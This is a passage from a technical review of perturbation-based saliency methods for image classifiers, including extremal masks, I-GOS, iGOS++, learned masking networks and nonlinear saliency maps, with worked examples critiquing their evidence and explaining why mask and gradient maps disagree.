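The 2017 masks beat the plain gradient by about one point on COCO with GoogLeNet. Extremal perturbations beat it by 12 to 22 points, though they come first in only one of the four columns. Part of this gain may come from post-processing. A nearly binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues added up the masks for four areas and smoothed the sum with a wide Gaussian. Smoothing tends to move the peak towards the middle of a region, which probably helps in this test.

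They also checked whether evidence accumulates steadily, meaning that the best larger region never scores lower than the best smaller one. For areas below a*, this held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation pictures. The figure is less impressive if they used the same six areas as elsewhere, because a picture with a* at 5% or 10% would have at most one smaller mask and pass automatically, and a picture with a* at 20% would allow only one comparison.

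The area loss also works inside a network. One layer of GoogLeNet produces 528 feature maps, or channels, and Fong and colleagues gave each channel one mask value that multiplies all its responses. They tried 21 set sizes, from one channel to all 528, and looked for the smallest set that kept the class score at its original level. In the example they plot, 25 channels were enough. They then averaged the masks over each class's pictures to find the channel that mattered most for that class, and generated images to show what it responds to. They show two such channels and judge them by eye, so this is more of an illustration than a test. The choice of fill matters here too, because setting most channels to zero may create a combination of responses that no ordinary photograph produces.

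Fong and colleagues make the stronger claim that no mask smaller than the extremal one keeps the output above the threshold. This follows if m_a is the best mask at each area, since every other mask of that area must then fail when m_a fails. But if only six areas are tested and the smallest that succeeds is 20%, a 10% mask may be ruled out while a 15% mask remains untested. The claim can also only cover smooth masks, because a ragged one might succeed with fewer pixels by creating an artefact. And gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find the best mask at any area. An extremal mask is therefore good evidence that its region is enough, but much weaker evidence that no smaller region would be.

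### Averaging the gradient over a path

The search can get stuck when either of two pieces of evidence is enough for the network to identify the class. Suppose the output is min(1, a + b), where a and b are the mask values of the two pieces, and the loss is the output plus a penalty of 0.05 for each unit removed. With the picture intact, the loss is 1. Removing both pieces would reduce it to 0.1, but removing a little of either leaves the output at 1 and adds to the penalty, so gradient descent stays where it is. Fong and Vedaldi avoid this by starting with a disc that already suppresses the class.

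Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, start from the intact picture and change the gradient instead. Their method, I-GOS, relies on the fact that the fully blurred picture is usually close to the lowest possible class output. At every step it averages the gradient over S = 20 pictures between the fully blurred one and the current one:

g(m) = (1/S) Σ_s ∂f_c(Φ(x₀; (s/S)·m))/∂m, for s = 1 to S

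In the small example, a + b is below 1 in nine of the 20 pictures, and in those nine the output responds to each piece. The average slope is therefore positive for both pieces, and a large step can remove both at once.

The update adds the ordinary slope of the area and smoothness penalties and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

m_new = clip(m − α·(g(m) + ∇penalties(m)))

I-GOS starts with a large step size α and shrinks it until the loss falls by at least 0.0001·α times the squared length of the combined gradient, or until α reaches a lower limit. It starts large because a small step would stay on the plateau. I-GOS also adds random noise to the picture at each of the 20 points, to make artefacts harder to find.

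The averaged gradient is the gradient of a different quantity, the class output averaged over the 20 pictures. I-GOS therefore has no guarantee of reaching the minimum of the original loss, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes stops at a local optimum. The 2019 version of Qi, Khorram and Li's *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* proves that if the blurred picture is the optimum of a quadratic function, the averaged gradient equals the plain gradient times (S + 1)/2S, where S is the number of points. For 20 points, this factor is 0.525. Averaging can therefore give a better direction only when the function behaves in a more complicated way, such as having plateaus.

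The final loss is the clearest evidence that ordinary mask optimisation gets stuck. Qi and colleagues ran I-GOS and the plain search on VGG19 with 28 by 28 masks and three sets of penalty weights. I-GOS reached average losses of 0.224, 0.374 and 0.610, against 0.335, 0.486 and 0.679 for the plain search. Both searches had the same objective, so the plain masks were, on average, clearly not the best available, though I-GOS may have missed better ones too.

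They also scored the maps by deletion and insertion on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. For deletion, they replaced pixels with blur in the order given by the map, strongest first, and measured the area under the curve of class probability. A low value means that the probability fell quickly. For insertion, they started from the blurred picture and restored pixels in the same order, so a high value is better. These are the scores for maps of 224 by 224 pixels:

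| Map | VGG19, deletion | VGG19, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mask optimisation | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.066 | 0.255 | 0.091 | 0.292 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.514 | 0.120 | 0.564 |
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.042 | 0.585 |

Integrated Gradients has a fairly good deletion score but by far the worst insertion score. Removing its scattered pixels is enough to break the classification, but inserting them is not enough to restore it. I-GOS also improves on plain mask optimisation more for insertion than for deletion on ResNet-50. It is only slightly better than Grad-CAM on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, with 0.161 versus 0.168 for deletion and 0.663 versus 0.652 for insertion.

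A lower deletion score can come with a worse mask. When Qi and colleagues dropped the smoothness penalty, the deletion score on VGG19 improved from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score worsened from 0.525 to 0.371. In their picture of a daddy longlegs, a spider-like animal with long, thin legs, the mask covered the whole legs when the search included noise. Without noise, it seemed to cut each leg in one place, which may be enough to lower the probability but leaves most of the evidence unmarked.

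On one Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card, I-GOS took 5.7 seconds per picture at 28 by 28, and plain mask optimisation took 14.7. RISE took 62 seconds at full resolution, while Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM took less than one. I-GOS needed about 13 steps, which still meant computing some 260 gradients, not counting the line search. Qi and colleagues found that I-GOS usually works poorly when the class probability is below 0.01 or the network's prediction is wrong. This is another reason to be careful with masks like those for GoogLeNet's misclassified sunglasses.

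### Deleting and inserting with one mask

*iGOS++* (2020) extends the method because earlier searches only removed evidence. The new search also rewards a high class output when the marked region is the only part left sharp. Leaving out the smoothness term, it minimises

f_c(Φ(x₀; m)) − f_c(Φ(x₀; 1 − m)) + λ‖1 − m‖₁

where m = 0 marks the region. A mask that merely cuts through the legs of a daddy longlegs does badly on the second term, because the fragments alone don't support the class.

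The smoothness penalty also changes, multiplying each jump in the mask by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the change in the picture's values at that point and σ is a setting. The factor is 1 in a flat area and only 0.018 where the picture changes by 2σ. The penalty is therefore small for a sharp mask edge along an object's outline but stays large for an edge across a uniform surface.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the Oregon State group's review of its own work, reports that the insertion score rose from 66 to 73% on a 7 by 7 grid, and from 59 to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Some increase was likely, since the search now optimises almost the same thing the score measures.

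A more convincing result comes from a classifier trained on over 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Some of the iGOS++ maps highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image, whereas coarse Grad-CAM maps highlighted the chest. When the researchers blurred everything except the character, including the chest, the network still predicted COVID-19 for some patients. Removing the characters from the data significantly improved how well the classifiers generalised. These two follow-up steps are much better evidence that the classifiers relied on the characters than the map alone, though the researchers used the map to decide where to look.

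Using one mask for both tasks loses some information. If either of two pieces is enough for the network, the joint objective marks both, because marking only one would leave the other to support the class. It also marks both if the network needs both, because one alone would not support the class. Separate deletion and preservation masks would distinguish these networks.

### Searching for smaller regions directly

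On a coarse grid, researchers can search without gradients. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each picture into 49 patches and looked for small sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the original class probability when the rest of the picture is blacked out or heavily blurred. They used beam search, which keeps a list of, for example, 15 promising sets. At each step, it adds one patch to each set, trying in turn the 15 unused patches that an existing saliency map ranks highest. It then runs the network on all the resulting sets and keeps the best 15 overall.

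With ten patches, about a fifth of the picture, beam search found a sufficient region for about 80% of ImageNet validation pictures, while Grad-CAM and I-GOS found one for only about 50%. So for many pictures, a small sufficient region existed that these maps missed. The lower figure for I-GOS may partly reflect its different objective, since it minimises the output after deletion, while beam search looks for regions to preserve. The comparison also leaves out extremal perturbations. Still, it is a good reason not to conclude from a single gradient-based search that no smaller region would be sufficient.

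Shitole and colleagues also found that a picture often has several sufficient regions. Their widest beam search found more than one in at least 31% of pictures, when any two regions could share at most one patch. A single preservation mask therefore often leaves out an alternative.

### Training a network to draw the mask

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, avoid a separate search for each picture. They train a masking network that takes a picture and a class and produces a mask in one pass. It learns by minimising

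λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f_c(Φ(x₀; m)) + λ₃·f_c(Φ(x₀; 1 − m))^λ₄

Here m = 1 marks the region. TV(m) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, and mean(m) keeps the region small. The third term is low when the region alone supports the class, and the last is low when the rest of the picture does not. The exponent λ₄ is set to 0.3 so that the last term still penalises low probabilities. Raising 0.01 to this power gives 0.25, and raising 0.0001 gives 0.06.

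They combine the two goals because pursuing each separately can produce very different regions. In a photograph of several seals, the smallest sufficient region showed part of one seal's face, and the classifier was still more than 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal stopped the classifier from recognising the class was much larger and included the evidence for all the seals.

Dabkowski and Gal trained their masking network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures. When given only correct labels, the network ignored the class and always marked the dominant object, so they supplied a false label 30% of the time and penalised any marked area in those cases. They also used blur as the fill half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, to stop the network from exploiting one particular fill.

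The trained network handles more than 100 pictures per second, while I-GOS takes several seconds per picture. Each new classifier needs its own masking network, so the training is only worthwhile for someone who wants many maps of the same classifier. For ResNet-50, the masks had a localisation error of 36.7%, which is lower than for any of Fong and Vedaldi's masks but not far below Agarwal and Nguyen's 38.56% for a box around the whole picture.

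It is less clear whether a learned mask explains an individual prediction. Dabkowski and Gal argue that iterative masks overfit to one picture and miss the classifier's general behaviour, but an explanation of a single prediction should capture the behaviour specific to that picture. After training, the masking network produces masks without running the classifier. It also contains a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects, so it could learn to outline the named object even where the classifier relies on something else. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean that the classifiers use the same evidence or that the masking networks share the same idea of an object. Blurring the marked region and running the classifier on the result is a quick way to check any one mask.

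### From one region to an order of pixels

A nearly binary mask doesn't rank the pixels inside its region. Running the search at several areas gives a rough ranking, but a smaller mask may not lie inside a larger one, since Fong and colleagues optimise each area separately. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for piece A alone, 0.3 for B or C alone, 0.7 for A with B or C, and 1 for B and C together. The best single piece is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking of the pieces gives the best region at both sizes.

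*Saliency As A Schedule Intuitive Image Attribution* belongs to the same line of optimisation methods and proposes treating saliency as a schedule, meaning an order for the pixels, instead of one fixed region. This matches deletion and insertion tests more closely, because both depend on the whole order. However, a single order has to compromise between region sizes, as in the example with A, B and C. Single masks are still used, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares a newer soft-mask method with iGOS++ and extremal perturbations.

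## Repeated blurring with a recomputed gradient

The searches described so far set how much of each pixel to keep, and leave fully kept pixels unchanged. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *When saliency goes off on a tangent*, proposed a procedure that also changes the pixels it keeps. At each step it blurs the pixels that the class output is least sensitive to, and shifts the picture's colours in the direction that raises the output. They call the results nonlinear saliency maps, in contrast to the linear map that the plain gradient gives.

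### One iteration

Rosenzweig and colleagues blur pixels rather than mask them with a flat colour. They report that once a flat-colour mask covers more than about 20% of the pixels, networks classify almost any picture as a "piece of a puzzle" or something similar, because the covered patches add information of their own. Random noise would also remove information, but the result would change from run to run.

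The user chooses a class, a sensitivity level L and a step size h. If x_t is the current picture and g is the gradient of the class output at x_t, one iteration is

x_{t+1} = clip(blur_L(x_t) + h·g)

In more detail:

1. Run the network on the current picture and backpropagate from the chosen class to get g.
2. At each pixel, compute the length of the gradient over the three colour channels, √(g_R² + g_G² + g_B²).
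3. Blur the pixels where this length is below L and leave the others sharp.
4. Add h·g to the picture, which pushes each colour value in the direction that raises the class output.
5. Clip all colour values to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Start again from step 1 with the edited picture, which generally has a different gradient.

With L = 0.2 and h = 0.1, a pixel with colour values (0.8, 0.5, 0.2) and gradient (0.3, 0.4, 0) has a gradient length of 0.5. This is above L, so the pixel stays sharp, and adding h times its gradient changes it to (0.83, 0.54, 0.2). A pixel with gradient (0.06, 0.08, 0) has a gradient length of 0.1, which is below L, so it is blurred. If blurring changes it to (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), adding h times its gradient then gives (0.406, 0.408, 0.4).

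The second pixel gets a push because the printed formula adds h·g to every pixel, although Rosenzweig and colleagues say the method enhances only the selected pixels. The push on a blurred pixel is always small, at most h·L = 0.02 per step in this example, but it could add up when most of the picture is blurred.

The saliency map shows the pixels below L in white instead of blurring them. The paper's formula for the map uses only the current gradient, so a pixel blurred earlier can reappear if its gradient grows. However, the text describes covering all blurred pixels. The two versions could give different maps, so anyone repeating the work would have to choose one. They would also have to choose L, h and the width of the blur, since the paper gives no values for them.

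Repeated blurs accumulate. Two Gaussian blurs with widths σ₁ and σ₂ have the combined width √(σ₁² + σ₂²), so twenty-five blurs of 2 pixels over the same area are equivalent to one of 10 pixels. The procedure can't undo a blur, so if it blurs pixels that the class score depends on, it can go past the best image and be unable to return to it. Fong and Vedaldi's mask search avoids this because it always starts from the original pixels and can reduce the blur again.

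Rosenzweig and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't generally converge, so they go back over the trajectory (the sequence of edited pictures) and return the points where the class probability was highest. This is a reasonable way to find a picture that strongly represents the class. But if the trajectory includes the original picture, the reported probability can't be lower than the original one, so an increase alone is weak evidence that the method has found the right region.

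### Reusing the first gradient

As a control, the procedure can keep using the gradient from the original picture. It then selects the same pixels and pushes in the same direction at every step, and the map becomes linear. The blur, the push and the clipping stay the same, so any difference between the two versions comes from recomputing the gradient.

A small example shows how the two versions can differ. Suppose an image has two values, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the class output is a·b, L = 0.5, h = 0.5, and blurring a value halves it. The gradient for each value is the other value, so at the start it is 0.3 for a and 0.9 for b, and both versions blur a and keep b.

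| Step | Recomputed: a | b | Output | First gradient reused: a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.38 |

After the first step, the new gradients are 0.75 for a and 0.60 for b. The recomputed version now keeps both, and its output rises quickly. The version without recomputation keeps blurring a, and its output peaks at 0.45 and then falls, so it would have to return an earlier picture. The recomputed gradients correctly show that the output depends on both values. But the recomputed version also changes those values, which raises the output from the original picture's 0.27 to 0.98.

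If the output is exactly linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the two versions always agree. A difference between them therefore shows that the gradient changed somewhere along the trajectory. Rosenzweig and colleagues also link the difference to the network's nonlinearity at the original picture. This link is less certain, because by the end of the trajectory most of the picture may be blurred, and the gradient may describe the network's behaviour far from the original picture.

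Agreement doesn't prove that the network is linear either. Suppose the output is a steep S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving along the curve changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so both versions rank the pixels in the same order and select the same top 5%.

The control also doesn't show why the gradient changed. Smilkov and colleagues found that derivatives can vary strongly between pictures that look identical, so recomputing the gradient after almost any small edit might change the map. A third version could test this by computing each new gradient at the original picture plus random noise as large as the edits so far. If its maps differed from the linear map by just as much, the difference would be weak evidence about the class. Averaging the gradient over several noisy copies at every step would also help. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional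 Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) points out that SmoothGrad, which uses this averaging, can extend other gradient-based methods.

### Eight photographs

Rosenzweig and colleagues applied the procedure to five well-known networks, mostly with ImageNet pictures. They show results for eight photographs and one network, Xception. For each photograph, they ran the procedure on the two most probable classes and show the picture at eight stages, from 0% to 95% of pixels blurred.

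They report that the method can take a class with a probability of only 0.01% and raise it above 95%. How much of the picture they had to blur first varied widely:

| Second-ranked class | Top class | Original probability of the second class | Share blurred before it took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | Tench | 0.27% | 5–10% |
| Whistle | Hummingbird | 0.06% | 5–10% |
| Border collie | English springer | 0.01% | 50–75% |
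| Sombrero | Cowboy hat | 0.01% | 75–95% |

Rosenzweig and colleagues interpret the threshold as the share of the picture that supports competing classes, which the blur has to destroy before the chosen class can dominate. They conclude that the threshold isn't directly related to the original probability and appears to depend on the "convexity" of the network, meaning how its function curves. The four cases don't support that conclusion very well, because the two classes with the higher starting probabilities needed the least blur and the two at 0.01% needed the most. Four pictures are too few to establish a relationship or rule one out, and the paper reports no measurement of curvature to compare with the thresholds.

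The amount of blur may also increase with the number of pushes. If the blurred share grows as the procedure runs, a class that takes over at 75% has received many more pushes than one that takes over at 5%, so the threshold partly measures how much enhancement the class needed. Rosenzweig and colleagues say that a different optimiser usually has little effect on the threshold, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they give no figures.

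Linear and nonlinear maps were compared in detail for two of the photographs, with 95% of the pixels masked. One photograph shows a hummingbird on a bird feeder. Both maps for "hummingbird" mark the bird. For "whistle", the linear map marks the bird and the feeder, while the nonlinear map marks only the feeder. The nonlinear map seems plausible, since part of a feeder could look like a whistle to a network.

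The other photograph shows a dog at the front left and another at the back right, with people, cars and parasols around them. Xception gave the photograph a score of 99.98% for "English springer". The linear maps for "English springer" and "Border collie" both mark the two dogs about equally. The nonlinear maps mark the front dog for "English springer" and the back dog for "Border collie". Rosenzweig and colleagues think the back dog is probably a springer too, but say this doesn't matter because the map is supposed to describe the network's classification, whether or not it is correct.

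An explanation can indeed be faithful to a model's mistake, so the map needs a check that doesn't depend on how sensible it looks. The contrast between the dogs is also hard to verify by eye. One test would be to blur each dog in turn in the original photograph and record the class score for "Border collie". If the nonlinear map is right, blurring the back dog should lower this score much more than blurring the front dog.

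In the hummingbird photograph, "whistle" took over after only 5–10% of the picture was blurred, yet its linear and nonlinear maps differ clearly. This also complicates Rosenzweig and colleagues' claim that the first gradient is sufficient, and nonlinearity relatively unimportant, when a class takes over almost immediately. The maps may differ because they come from the 95% stage, long after "whistle" had taken over. Even so, an early threshold doesn't seem to guarantee that the two maps agree.

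*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (2021), a version of the same paper with a new title, adds three other methods for these two photographs:

| Method | Hummingbird and whistle | English springer and Border collie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Bird for one, bird and feeder for the other | Both dogs for both breeds |
| Nonlinear map | Bird for one, feeder for the other | A different dog for each breed |
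| Grad-CAM | Comparable to the nonlinear map | Front dog for springer, both dogs for collie |
| SmoothGrad | No meaningful map for whistle | No meaningful map for collie |
| Occlusion | No meaningful map for whistle | No meaningful map for collie |

Grad-CAM separated the bird from the feeder about as well as the nonlinear map did, even though it takes all its derivatives at the original, unedited picture. Recomputing the gradient was therefore not necessary for this separation, and using the network's internal feature maps was enough. The nonlinear map gave a clearly more specific answer than Grad-CAM only for the dogs, and it isn't known whether that answer is correct.

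This is very little evidence. Rosenzweig and colleagues call their examples randomly chosen, but they picked these two for closer comparison because they looked nonlinear, and they judged the maps by eye. They plot the class probabilities for the recomputed and reused gradients side by side, which is a good way to present the control, but they don't summarise the difference over a larger set of pictures. The bibliography dblp lists their paper only as a preprint. There seems to be no journal or conference version, replication or later paper citing it, although an obscure one could exist. They say the real test will be applications such as medical images and material defects, which they didn't study.

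### Blurring the selected pixels

The retitled version also includes a more objective check. For both classes of each photograph, Rosenzweig and colleagues blurred the pixels that the nonlinear map had selected at the 95% level and measured the probability of that class. It fell in 14 of the 16 cases. This is the paper's best evidence that the maps mark pixels the network uses, because the test removes information from the image without enhancing anything.

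The exceptions were "swimming trunks" in a photograph that Xception classified as an ice lolly, and "goldfish" in the photograph of a tench. Blurring the selected pixels raised both probabilities. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that neither class relies on fine detail, so blurring doesn't remove the evidence for either. This could well be true of a goldfish, which is recognisable by its colour. It is less convincing for swimming trunks, because blurring lowered the probability of "swimming trunks" in another of the eight photographs, where it was the top class.

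Both exceptions are second-ranked classes, so another possible explanation is that the blurred pixels supported the top class even more strongly, and blurring them raised the second class's probability through the softmax. Tench and goldfish are both fish, so their scores may well depend on many of the same pixels. Since the tench had a probability of 99.70%, reducing it by one percentage point could more than quadruple the goldfish's 0.27%. Measuring the class scores before the softmax would show whether the goldfish's own score had risen.

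In the 14 successes, blurring the pixels chosen by the linear map, or an equal number of other pixels on the same object, might have lowered the probabilities just as much. Without tests of these alternatives, the check supports the claim that the selected pixels matter, but not the claim that the nonlinear map selects better ones. As with GoogLeNet's misclassified sunglasses, the weakest classes also have probabilities so close to zero that blurring can hardly lower them.

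### What the push adds

The larger problem is the rise to 95%. A targeted adversarial attack changes a picture until the network assigns it to a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes an attack of this kind that targets the class the network considers least likely:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α·sign(∇ log P_target(x_t)))

The sign function moves every colour value up or down by the same amount α, and the clipping keeps the picture close to the original. If the class output is a probability, the logarithm changes only the length of the gradient, so for the same picture, this attack and the push in the nonlinear method move each colour value in the same direction. The main differences are that the nonlinear method takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, adds blur, and limits colour values only to the valid range.

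*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the repeated least-likely-class attack can cause misclassification in more than 99% of cases. One reason is that small changes to many pixels add up, even if no single pixel has much effect. Raising a class's probability from 0.01% to 95% requires its score to gain about 12 relative to the competing classes. If each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture moves by 0.01, or 1% of the colour range, in the helpful direction, and the score difference has a slope of 0.01 for each, the total gain is about 15, which is enough.

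When an enhanced picture reaches 95% for "whistle", the push may have added the evidence for a whistle, so the score doesn't show that the original feeder contained strong evidence for one. Several of the examples are also fairly easy targets because they pair similar classes: springers and collies, cowboy hats and sombreros, and tench and goldfish. Hummingbirds and whistles are an exception. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers can easily make a network confuse two similar classes, such as Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and that targeting the least likely class avoids such trivial cases.

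Recomputing the gradient may make this problem worse. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the same contrast between methods that take one large step in the first direction and methods that take many small steps, adjusting the direction each time. The repeated methods can exploit the network more precisely, but their patterns can be fragile. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), one-step patterns were robust to being photographed, while patterns from repeated methods were not. Recomputation could therefore owe part of its advantage to finely tuned patterns. Photographing the enhanced pictures, or shifting them by a few pixels, would be an easy way to test this.

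An attack can still help explain a classifier. *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021) builds explanations from adversarial changes, but penalises the perceptual distance between the original picture and the altered one. The penalty limits the extremely large effects that a small, carefully chosen change can have in a deep network. The nonlinear method has no such penalty, so the user must rely on the step size and number of steps to keep the changes small.

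Rosenzweig and colleagues argue that their method needs both of its steps. They say that blurring alone only removes information until the network can't reliably assign the picture to any class, and that pushing alone drives colour values to the limits of their range and stops there, without adding much to the classification. They report no results for either step alone.

The claim about pushing is surprising given earlier work. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, followed the gradient for a chosen class, and quickly reached a confidence above 99.99% with images that people couldn't recognise. Differences in the networks, step sizes and limits on colour values may explain the different outcome. But the result shows that pushing can be enough on its own, even when the starting picture contains no object.

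The same work combined gradient steps with a slight blur, or with setting the weakest 20% of pixels to zero, to make the generated images more recognisable. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar combination that sets pixels with low gradients to zero. These methods generate pictures of what a network associates with a class. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) treats such gradient ascent as separate from Fong and Vedaldi's search for important regions. The nonlinear method combines the two. It starts from a real photograph and reports a region, but chooses the region using pictures it has partly generated.

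An ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, could separate the two contributions. After a normal run, take the final region and make three versions of the photograph:

- **Blur only:** the original, unpushed pixels inside the region, and blur everywhere else.
- **Push only:** the changes made by the push inside the region, added to the original photograph, with no blur.
- **Both:** the pushed pixels inside the region, and blur everywhere else.

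If blur alone raises "whistle" to 95%, the original feeder pixels are sufficient for that class once the blur has removed the evidence for competing classes. If the class reaches 95% only with the push, the rise is not evidence about the original pixels, although the region may still be where changes most easily raise the class score. In the earlier example with a and b, the final map keeps both values, so nothing is blurred. Restoring their original values brings the output back from 0.98 to 0.27, so the push accounts for the entire rise.

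Running the full method on photographs that contain nothing like a whistle would provide a baseline. If they reach 95% after a similar number of steps, we can't use that figure to tell a picture with real evidence for the class from one without it. Each of these tests needs only the existing procedure and a few extra runs of the network, so running them on thousands of pictures instead of eight would take little compute.

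## Why the two kinds of map disagree

An optimised mask and a gradient map can mark different parts of a photograph even when the network is linear. They can also differ because the network's gradient at the original photograph doesn't predict its response to a large blur. Starting with a case in which the two maps must agree helps to separate these causes.

### When the output is linear in the mask

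Let F(m) be the network's output for a picture edited with the mask m, and suppose that

F(m) = b₀ + Σ_u c_u·m(u)

Here b₀ is the output when the fill replaces everything, and c_u is the amount that pixel u adds when the mask keeps it. The numbers c_u are the mask gradient, which is the same for every mask because F is linear. Without a smoothness penalty, the deletion objective becomes

λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + F(m) = constant + Σ_u (c_u − λ)·m(u)

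Each pixel now contributes separately. The best mask sets m(u) to 0 where c_u is above λ and to 1 where it is below, so the deletion mask is the mask gradient thresholded at λ. A 300-step search would give no more information than one backward pass.

The preservation mask keeps exactly the pixels with c_u above λ, so it marks the same region as the deletion mask. A smoothness penalty can change that region, but the change is the same for both masks because the penalty has the same value for a mask and its inverse. If deletion and preservation searches with the same settings mark clearly different regions, either F is nonlinear or at least one search did not find its best mask.

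The plain gradient can still disagree with the mask, because it ignores the fill. Suppose a linear classifier has these weights for four grey pixels, and λ is 0.1:

| Pixel | Weight (plain gradient) | Original minus fill | c_u (mask gradient) | Deletion mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.180 | removes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | keeps |
| 3 | −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.200 | keeps |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | removes |

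The mask removes pixels 1 and 4, which have the smallest gradients in absolute value. Pixel 2 has by far the largest gradient, but blurring hardly changes it, as might happen in a smooth patch of sky. Pixel 3 counts against the class, so removing it would raise the output. The classifier is linear and the two maps still disagree completely, so a disagreement with the plain gradient doesn't prove that a network is nonlinear.

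Koenen and Wright describe the same dependence on a reference value. For a linear model, they expect a good attribution to be proportional to β_i·x_i, the input's coefficient times its value. Shapley values instead measure each input relative to its average, giving β_i·x_i − β_i·E[X_i], which is the mask gradient when the fill is the average value.

It is therefore fairer to compare the mask with the mask gradient, using the same fill, grid and output for both. Even then, a smoothness penalty can make the mask drop an isolated pixel with a high c_u. Variable-width blur is a more serious problem because its derivative is zero at the intact picture, so the mask gradient is blank even for a linear classifier. A class probability is also nonlinear in the mask, even when all the class scores are linear, because the softmax that converts scores to probabilities is nonlinear.

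### When other attribution methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues proved a related result for five methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion of one input at a time, and two methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. A map has the property they call Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, its values for those inputs add up to the fall in the output when all n are set to zero. All five methods have this property for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. In that case they produce identical maps.

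This property fails for a nonlinear model because a map has too few values to describe how the model responds. With three regions, a map has three values, but there are seven ways to remove at least one region, and a nonlinear model can respond differently to each.

Attribution methods can also agree on a nonlinear function, so the theorem doesn't let us infer linearity from their agreement. For example, f = max(0, x₁ − x₂) is nonlinear and outputs 2 at the point (3, 1). Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT all attribute 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂ there, using a baseline of zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by only 2, because the output can't go below zero. The attributions add up to the output, so this example is also an exception to Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions.

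Ancona and colleagues also measured how well the methods predict the effect of removing inputs in trained networks. For each set size, they removed 100 random sets of inputs from each of about a thousand examples and correlated the changes in output with the summed attributions of the removed inputs. In a very shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size. The network apparently added up the words, mostly ignoring context. In Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods predicted poorly even whether a removal would raise or lower the output.

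### The size of the error

The first-order prediction error is the actual change in the output after a removal, minus the change that the gradient predicts. If R is the set of removed pixels, the mask gradient predicts a change of −Σ ∂F/∂m(u), summed over R, so

error = F(after) − F(before) + Σ_{u in R} ∂F/∂m(u)

*GAUGE* (2026), a paper on classifiers that combine several kinds of input, bounds the error in the gradient's prediction when the function is smooth. The error is at most H/2 times the square of the distance between the original and the replacement, where H limits how fast the slope can change on the straight line between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound, so the gradient can predict the effect of a faint blur almost exactly and still be wrong about a full blur of the same region.

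One input in Koenen and Wright's simulation contributes its square to the outcome. If the input is 1.5, its contribution is 2.25 and the slope is 3, so the gradient predicts that the outcome will fall by 4.5 when the input is set to zero. The outcome actually falls by 2.25. The error is therefore also 2.25, which equals the bound because H is 2 here.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) analyses the same error in language models, where researchers replace activations inside the network instead of pixels. It derives a bound on the error that would remain after a correction for curvature. The bound depends on how fast the curvature changes, which the paper estimates from three points on the path. It held for 82% of the tested cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. In the remaining cases, the curvature must have changed faster than estimated.

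The bound doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks because they are not smooth. Their slope is constant within small regions of the input space and changes abruptly at the borders, so a gradient that gives the exact change in output within one region can be badly wrong outside it.

### Redundant evidence and saturation

Suppose either of two regions is enough for most of the output, and a third region adds a little on its own:

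F = 0.9·min(1, m₁ + m₂) + 0.1·m₃

At the intact picture, the mask gradient is (0, 0, 0.1). Regions 1 and 2 have no slope because m₁ + m₂ is 2, far above the point at which the output stops rising. This is saturation. The table compares several removals, with λ = 0.2:

| Regions removed | Output predicted by the gradient | Actual output | Deletion objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
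| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |

The best deletion mask removes regions 1 and 2 and keeps region 3, so it marks exactly the regions that the gradient map leaves blank. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing any one region and is wrong only when both redundant regions are removed.

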